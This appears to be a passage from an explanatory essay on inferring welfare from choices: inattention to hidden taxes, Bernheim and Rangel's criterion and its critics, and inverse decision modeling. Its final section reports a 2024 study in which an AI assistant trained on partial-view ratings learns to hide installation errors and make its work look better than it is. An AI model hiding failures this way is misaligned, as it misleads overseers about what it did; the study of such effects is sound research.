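A higher tax also attracts more attention. Suppose the tax in the example rises from $1 to $3, and everybody's weight on it rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Shoppers now act as if the tax had risen from 25 cents to $1.50, so the excess burden increases by $43.75. If the weight had stayed at 0.25, it would have increased by only $10. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's estimates similarly imply that the cost of tripling existing taxes is 336 per cent higher when the change in attention is included.

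Inattention also affects how a tax is split between buyers and sellers. Chetty and colleagues compare two markets in which supply hardly responds to price and a tax increase that raises the full price by 1 per cent reduces demand by 0.3 per cent. In the first, buyers notice the tax but are not very sensitive to price. In the second, buyers are three times as sensitive to price but give the tax a weight of only 0.3. Sellers absorb about 75 cents of each dollar of tax in the first market and 27 cents in the second, where a small price cut wins back the lost customers. A researcher who measured only the response to the tax could not distinguish the two markets.

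Hidden taxes can do substantial harm even when they don't change how much of the taxed good people buy. Somebody who overlooks the tax on a car may buy the same car as before and then have too little left for food, when they would have preferred a cheaper car and more to eat. The example with the $10 product leaves out this harm, which is reasonable for deodorant because it takes up so little of a household's budget.

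### Which choices should count?

These calculations use purchases at fully visible prices to infer what the goods are worth to people, and purchases with the hidden tax to measure what people actually do. Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose what is best for them when they can see the full price. They also assume that the tax affects people only through what they end up buying, which leaves out the effort of working out the full price.

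The researchers present their method as an application of a general approach by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who wanted to judge welfare from choices without explaining them. As Masatlioglu and colleagues describe it, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks y above x if people sometimes choose y when x is available and never choose x when y is available. It does not rank x and y if people sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

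Masatlioglu and colleagues object that even this cautious rule can reverse a person's true preferences. In a version of their example, a shopper likes oats best, then muesli, rice flakes and cornflakes, but looks only in the first aisle of the supermarket, which has room for two products. Cornflakes and rice flakes go there whenever they are in stock, muesli is too bulky to share the aisle with cornflakes, and oats go there only if there is still space after the store has placed everything else. The shopper therefore never buys muesli when cornflakes are in stock, and buys cornflakes when the store stocks only those two. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, she is better off with cornflakes than with muesli, even though she prefers muesli.

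The method based on removing options gets this right. When the store has all four products, she buys rice flakes. If the cornflakes run out, muesli moves to the first aisle and she switches to it, so she prefers rice flakes to cornflakes. If the rice flakes also run out, she switches to oats, so she prefers muesli to rice flakes, and therefore to cornflakes.

Bernheim and Rangel can reply that their approach lets an analyst discard choices people made under a misunderstanding. Chetty and colleagues did this when they declined to treat choices made with the tax hidden as evidence of what people want. An analyst who knew that the shopper never saw the second aisle could likewise discard her choice of cornflakes. But knowing that requires a theory of how the shopper chooses or separate evidence about what she saw, so the objection still applies to anyone who has only a list of her purchases.

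Critics of both sides say the analyst's own values decide what counts as a mistake. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational person inside each real one, whose consistent preferences would appear if the errors were removed. They saw little evidence that such preferences exist. Armstrong and Mindermann have a related doubt, because people disagree about what is irrational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 about the gambles that had troubled Savage, some thought the rational answer was the one that follows his axioms, and others disagreed. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

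How serious this charge is depends on the kind of mistake. Shoppers pay the tax whether or not they think of it, so those who shopped without the tags were wrong about a fact. That is the reason to reject the opposite conclusion, that their purchases were right and the tags make people buy too little deodorant. Eva was also wrong about a fact, and would presumably say so when she reached the locked door. In both cases the analyst still makes a value judgement, that people's own wishes matter and that we should judge the results by the facts, but most of those people would accept it. Somebody who breaks Savage's axioms with full knowledge of the odds has no false belief to correct, so an analyst who calls that choice a mistake needs another argument and should not present the conclusion as something the data showed.

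### Programs that learn what people want

Computer scientists face the same problem when they write programs to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Early methods assumed that people choose perfectly or make only random errors. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes a framework in which the analyst fixes some features of the decision-maker and estimates the rest. These features may include the person's goals, their beliefs about how the world works, and how well they update those beliefs. For example, an analyst could fix what doctors are trying to achieve and estimate how far their beliefs about patients differ from what the test results justify.

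Jarrett and colleagues accept that the analyst has to assume something about the agent's goals or beliefs, because otherwise any goal would fit. The program's inference depends on that assumption. If the analyst assumes Eva wanted dinner, the program will infer that she thought the restaurant was open, but if the analyst assumes her beliefs were correct, it will infer that she likes walking.

An analyst's assumptions about people are always somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred goal. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that, in the worst case, a tiny unmodelled bias in a person's behaviour can make the inferred goal arbitrarily wrong. They also found conditions under which the error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people are therefore useful where those conditions hold, but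 predicting behaviour almost perfectly does not by itself guarantee that the inferred goal is nearly right.

Developers also train AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems did, and Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the raters may not see everything. Suppose that an AI assistant tries to install a program and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or hide it. A rater who sees only the log will prefer the one without the error, believing that the installation worked. If the training method assumes that the rater saw everything, it will treat the rating as a preference for hidden failures, and the assistant will learn to hide them.

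Lang and colleagues proved that training on such ratings can lead a system to make its work look better than it is, or to take wasteful steps to make a good impression. They also considered a training method that includes a correct model of what the evaluator sees and believes. The ratings are then sometimes enough to work out what the evaluator wants, but in other cases several goals would produce the same ratings, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not show which goal the evaluator has.
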